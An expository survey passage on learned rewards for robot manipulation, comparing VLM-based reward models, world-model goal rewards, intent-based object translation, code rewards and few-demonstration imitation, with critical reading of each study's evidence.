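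### How a vision-language model scores a robot

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. To use one as a reward model, you give it camera images of the robot and a task description, such as "open the drawer", and ask for a score. This requires no demonstrations of the new task, because the model relies on its general training and usually on extra training with recordings of other robot tasks.

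In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three reward models, each starting from Qwen3-VL, an open VLM with 8 billion parameters. One estimates progress from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, one predicts whether the task is complete, and one picks which of two images is closer to the goal. The training videos came from 24 sources: 20 collections of robot recordings, two of people handling objects, and two simulators. The researchers took eleven evenly spaced frames from each video and labelled them by their position rather than by hand, so a frame 30 percent of the way through counts as 0.3 progress.

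In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) instead score a whole attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). They chose this scale after testing learned rewards on three simulated tasks. Policies improved more slowly with a learned success-or-failure signal than with a learned progress score. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale and are easier for people to label consistently.

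### Why progress models need failures

Most robot recordings show successes, because people collected them to train policies. Suppose every training video shows a robot lifting a cup, with progress labels that rise from 0 to 1. A model can fit these labels by detecting whether the cup is off the table, but it can also fit them using the arm's height or the time elapsed in the video. The Procgen reward models may have relied on elapsed time. If the gripper closes beside the cup and the arm rises empty, either shortcut still gives a progress score of 1.

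In 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed rewinding demonstrations to create failures. For example, a video of a robot lifting a cup can play forward to 60 percent and then backward to 30 percent, so the robot seems to start lifting the cup and then put it back. The progress label rises and falls to match. A model can no longer fit the labels by tracking only time, but it can still fit them by tracking the arm's height, because the arm goes down with the cup.

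Lee and colleagues object that rewinding ignores what the video shows. They keep the video and change the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove counts as partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and as failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short to show incomplete attempts. A language model writes the new instructions, and a VLM rejects examples whose scores don't match the video.

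Neither method produces an arm that rises empty after a missed grasp. For such cases the dataset includes RoboArena, a collection of real attempts by robot policies that people scored. This is how each kind of data affects three shortcuts in the cup example:

| Training data | Later is better | Higher arm is better | Higher arm above the named object is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | fits | fits | fits |
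| Rewound successes | ruled out | fits | fits |
| Successes with wrong instructions | ruled out | ruled out | fits |
| Real missed grasps | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |

When Lee and colleagues removed their artificial failures from the training data of a 4-billion-parameter model, its average error on their benchmark rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale. When they removed only the shortened videos, the error rose to 1.08.

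However, most of the benchmark comes from the same process that generated the artificial failures, although people checked every test example. On the RoboArena part, which has natural failures, the error was 0.81 when the model was trained with the artificial failures and 0.80 without them. The experiment therefore shows that training on artificial failures helps a model recognise more artificial failures, but it is less clear whether it helps with real failures on robots that have none in the training data.

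### Scoring tasks the model hasn't seen

The full RoboReward training set has about 45,000 scored videos, and the benchmark has 2,831 from 14 types of robot. No task description appears in both. But the researchers split each source by task, not by robot or scene, so the benchmark mainly tests new instructions.

The 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model had the lowest average error of the 22 models tested, at 0.67. GPT-5 mini had 0.69, and the VLM that RoboReward started from had 0.89. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, had 0.91. These competitors date from 2025, so newer general-purpose models may do better.

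A reward model with a low average error across many robots can still have large errors on some of them. RoboReward's error was 1.39 on recordings from one two-armed robot. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.28 on one collection to 1.37 on another. Someone with a particular robot should therefore check the model on recordings from that robot before using its scores as a reward.

The accuracy figures in *Large Reward Models* are harder to interpret. On held-out data, the progress model's average error was 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the original VLM. If the test frames are spread evenly over the eleven levels, as the training frames are, answering 0.5 every time would give an error of 0.27. But a constant answer is useless as a reward, and the error is measured against a frame's position in the video, which is a crude measure of progress because a robot may pause or correct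 itself.

Comparing the scores with a simulator's own record of progress is more informative. The progress model ordered 80 percent of pairs correctly in attempts by Wu and colleagues' starting policy, and 93 percent in attempts by policies trained with learned rewards. If the agent had learned to exploit the model's mistakes, as happened in Reacher, its accuracy would probably have fallen.

### Do more accurate rewards train better policies?

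Lee and colleagues trained policies in simulation with reward models taken from different stages of training. The reward models' accuracy on held-out attempts had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of the resulting policies. This seems to conflict with the experiments by Tien and colleagues, where agents trained on rewards with over 90 percent accuracy usually failed.

The difference has two likely causes. First, the models Lee and colleagues compared included the original VLM with no reward training, so part of the correlation comes from very bad rewards producing bad policies. Second, their agent started as a policy trained on demonstrations. Their training algorithm, DSRL, changes the random noise that this policy turns into actions, so the agent mostly chooses among actions the policy could already produce and has much less freedom to find something like the spinning arm.

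They then tried two tasks on a real robot arm, in scenes that the reward model hadn't trained on. Each policy practised for 6,000 steps, and these are its success rates over 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

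This is good evidence that a reward model can be useful in a new scene without new demonstrations for the reward. The more accurate model also produced the better policies, but this compares only two models. With 20 trials per policy, RoboReward's shortfall against human rewards could be due to chance.

Wu and colleagues tested a wider set of reward models on tasks from ManiSkill3, a simulator that wasn't among their 24 sources. They started from a pretrained policy that had learned to imitate demonstrations and trained it further on each reward:

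| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 55.6% |
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |
| *Large Reward Models*, progress | 58.9% |
| *Large Reward Models*, completion | 57.0% |
| Original VLM, progress | 54.4% |
| Original VLM, completion | 57.6% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 53.4% |

Even the simulator's reward added only five points, so a good learned reward would be hard to distinguish from a weak one in this test. Each result also comes from a single training run. The starting policy's score had a standard deviation of 3.3 points between evaluations, about as large as the gain from the progress reward.

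Further training with RoboReward did worse than no further training, even though RoboReward came first on its own benchmark. RoboReward was trained to score finished attempts, but this experiment used it to give a score every ten steps. So a model that judges outcomes accurately may not guide an agent towards them well. Adding the paper's three rewards together didn't help either, giving 55.3 percent.

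On real robots, Wu and colleagues used the progress model as a filter. They recorded 60 attempts per task by the starting policy, discarded those with low scores, duplicated the best ones, and trained the policy to imitate what was left. Each success rate is from 60 trials:

| Task | Starting policy | Filtered by the original VLM | Filtered by *Large Reward Models* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
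| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

Filtering is safer than optimising the reward directly because the agent never searches for new behaviour with a high score. Inaccurate scores can still do damage, as the original VLM's did on the drawer task. The specialised model improved performance on all four tasks, but the experiment didn't test the improved policies in new layouts.

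### Rewards from an imagined goal

Tang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *RoboScape-R*, get a reward from a world model, a network that predicts what the camera will see next. Given the first image and an instruction, the model generates a video of the task and keeps the final frame as a picture of the goal. The agent earns more as its camera image comes to resemble that picture, plus a bonus when a second world model predicts that the task is finished. (The printed formula uses a measure of difference between images, so its sign is presumably reversed in practice.)

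One study compared four kinds of reward on a pick-and-place task in a scene outside the training data. The world-model reward and a hand-written rule that reads the simulator's state both rose sensibly during the task. A reward computed from the world model's internal representation did worse, and one from a separate small network that looks at images did worst. Both of these weaker rewards had learned to reproduce the values of a hand-written reward in familiar scenes.

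The comparison uses a single successful trajectory, so it doesn't show whether any of these rewards would be low for a failed one. Results from trained policies look stronger at first. In new scenes, the pretrained policy OpenVLA averaged 87 percent over four tasks after training in the world model and 57 percent after training in the simulator with the hand-written reward.

But the first policy practised in several scenes and the second in only one. The hand-written reward works in any scene, so the lack of varied practice is more likely than the reward to have held the second policy back. The paper is also inconsistent about how new the test scenes were. The main text mentions unseen objects, while the supplement describes only new combinations of familiar objects and containers.

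The researchers collected 1,000 trajectories for each task in each of 80 scenes and trained the world models on 80 percent of those scenes, so this is also not a method for learning from a few demonstrations.

### GIFT: asking what the demonstration was for

Suppose someone shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, and the next class needs modelling clay. A reward for moving the paintbrush into the bag has nothing useful to contribute. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, keep the learned reward and use a language model to translate the new scene into the old one:

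1. Learn a reward from the demonstrations with maximum-entropy IRL, as a weighted sum of features such as the distance to each object.
2. Give the language model descriptions of the demonstrations and of ordinary trajectories in the same scenes, such as the shortest path. Ask what intent explains the difference. The answer might be "pack art supplies".
3. In the new scene, ask which objects matter for that intent. Each one that does takes the place of a training object with the same role, and the others become distractors.
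4. Score the new trajectory as if it contained the training objects.

If f is the translation and R is the learned reward, the score of a new trajectory ξ is

R_new(ξ) = R(f(ξ))

The translation changes what each object is but keeps its position. Clay is therefore treated as a paintbrush located where the clay is, so the reward can handle a new object in a new place without retraining.

The researchers compared this approach with translations based on how objects look, on the similarity of their descriptions, and on a language model's judgement without a stated intent. Matching by appearance tends to pair a paintbrush with a broomstick, while matching by description pairs it with a toothbrush. A simulated robot arm had four tasks: carrying a mug, sweeping up around a spill, packing a bag and putting things in a drawer. The test scenes had new objects and random positions.

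On each task, GIFT was best at predicting which of two trajectories the person would prefer. It beat the next best method by 20 percent on the bag and drawer tasks and by 7 percent on the other two. One of the other methods also used a language model, so inferring the intent seems to help beyond the model's general knowledge.

The abstract gives the number of unseen objects as more than 50. However, the experiments section gives 50-odd as the total, which the researchers split between training and testing, so fewer may have been unseen.

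Choosing the better of two trajectories is also an easier test than training an agent, as the Reacher reward showed. On a real robot arm, the method scored only sets of four possible trajectories, each with a different object, and it favoured packing the clay and storing a valuable phone.

A harder problem is that the same demonstrations can support several intents. A detour around lava in layout A could mean "avoid lava", "avoid dangerous ground" or "stay on dry floor". The mud in layout E gets the full lava penalty if the intent is "stay on dry floor", but counts as ordinary floor if it is "avoid lava". The demonstrations don't show which intent is right, so the penalty depends on how the language model words it. Its wording may often match common sense, but Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the level of abstraction can vary unpredictably and that the method doesn't yet ask the user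 when it is uncertain.

They also prove that the translation causes little error if states that the language model considers similar have similar rewards. This relies on the important assumption that the language model judges similarity correctly. The tests also gave the method the name of every object, whereas a robot would normally have to recognise objects from camera images.

### Rewards written as code

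A language model can also write the reward as a program, as in *GRACE*. The model only has to find a short program that fits the data, so its knowledge of how tasks usually work could help it infer what a few demonstrations leave out.

The BabyAI results are evidence that a written rule can carry over to new layouts, but they don't test unfamiliar objects. The programs also read a labelled map instead of camera images. GIFT partly addresses unfamiliar objects by translating them, but it also needs their names.

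### The case for skipping the reward

If a pretrained robot policy can learn a task by copying a few demonstrations, there may be no need to infer a reward. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested this on a low-cost arm that had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. The policies π0.5 and SmolVLA had already trained on other robot data. ACT and Diffusion Policy started from scratch, apart from their image encoders. These are the success rates:

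| Policy | 12 demos | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, pretrained | 40% | 70% | 68% | 75% | 73% |
| SmolVLA, pretrained | 5% | 10% | 53% | 35% | 38% |
| ACT | 3% | 28% | 45% | 93% | 88% |
| Diffusion Policy | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |

With 12 or 25 demonstrations, π0.5 was clearly the best. With 100 or more, its pretraining gave no measurable advantage over ACT. SmolVLA's results show that pretraining alone isn't enough. π0.5 itself succeeded in only 4 of 110 attempts when Cowling fine-tuned it with small add-on adapters instead of training the whole part of the network that produces actions.

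Most of these figures come from 40 attempts, and some of Diffusion Policy's from only 20. When the same trained policy was tested twice, on ten attempts each time, the results differed by two successes on average. Every policy also trained for the same number of steps however many demonstrations it received, so some of the plateaus may be due to too little training rather than a limit on what more data can do.

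Diffusion Policy showed a basic weakness of copying when it learned to stay still from recordings that began a few seconds before the operator moved. It failed to start moving in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the waiting from the recordings, it failed to start in 15 of 150. A reward for getting the ball into the basket wouldn't have encouraged waiting, although a reward learned from the same recordings might have.

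The test conditions were also close to those in the demonstrations. The balls started in random positions in both, and the main difference was that the room was darker during the test. These results therefore don't show how well the policies would work with new objects or in a new room.

NVIDIA's GR00T 2, released in November 2026, needs far fewer demonstrations. *Practice Makes Precise*, NVIDIA's own account (Docca, 2026), reports that in a test of 50 tasks, GR00T 2 succeeded 71 percent of the time with one demonstration per task and 95 percent with five. With none, it completed 40 of the tasks at least once. That is a weaker measure than average success, which was 40 percent according to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

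GR00T 2 can also learn from demonstrations by a different body. 易 reports that a robot lined and wetted a laboratory filter in 65 percent of attempts after seeing only people do it, although it still needed general movement data for its own body. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that one of its robot models can adapt to a new body with a few hours of data. Behavioural cloning without pretraining would have no obvious way to learn from human demonstrations, because a person's hand movements aren't commands for a robot arm.

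These results weaken the standard argument for IRL, at least for short tasks that someone can demonstrate on the spot. Five demonstrations take a few minutes, whereas using a reward also requires the robot to practise, which risks reward hacking. But the results are not broken down by how much the test scenes differed from the demonstrated ones. In *The Imitator Game*, success fell sharply when the robot had to achieve the same result by a different method.

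The variety of demonstrations matters more than their number, both for copying and for learning rewards. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a survey, concludes that policies generalise better with more varied scenes, objects and tasks, while extra demonstrations of the same object in the same scene stop helping after about fifty. A larger pretrained network can also replace some demonstrations. In *ScaleVLA* (2026), a policy built on a 552-billion-parameter model did better on one set of tasks than a 2-billion-parameter version trained on five times as many demonstrations. The advantage of large networks generally shrank as the number of demonstrations grew.

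Rewards and imitation also work well together. The policies that RoboReward improved on the real arm had first learned by imitation. A reward adds less if imitation from five demonstrations already succeeds 95 percent of the time, and is more useful when imitation still fails often and the robot can practise safely.

### Which changes have these methods faced?

The tests differ so much that their success rates can't be compared directly:

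| Work | Demonstrations of the new task | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | None for the reward model | Instructions, and two scenes on a real arm |
| Wu and colleagues | None for the reward model | A simulator and its tasks, and four tasks on two real robots |
| Tang and colleagues | None in the test scenes | Combinations of objects and containers, possibly new objects |
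| Amin and colleagues | A small set of training scenes | Objects and their positions |
| *GRACE* | 8 | Levels from the same generator |
| Cowling | 12 to 200 | Ball positions like those in training, and dimmer light |
| Docca | 0 to 5 | Tasks, and sometimes the robot's body |
| *ScaleVLA* | 30 or 100 | Simulated kitchens |

None of the reward tests deliberately changed the transition law while keeping the task the same, as the icy floor does in layout A. A model that scores the final image has an advantage under such a change, because an open drawer looks the same however slippery the handle was. A progress model may not have this advantage. If the robot has to move more slowly or take a different route, its arm will be in unfamiliar positions for much of the attempt, and a model that learned to judge progress from the arm's position could give the wrong score.
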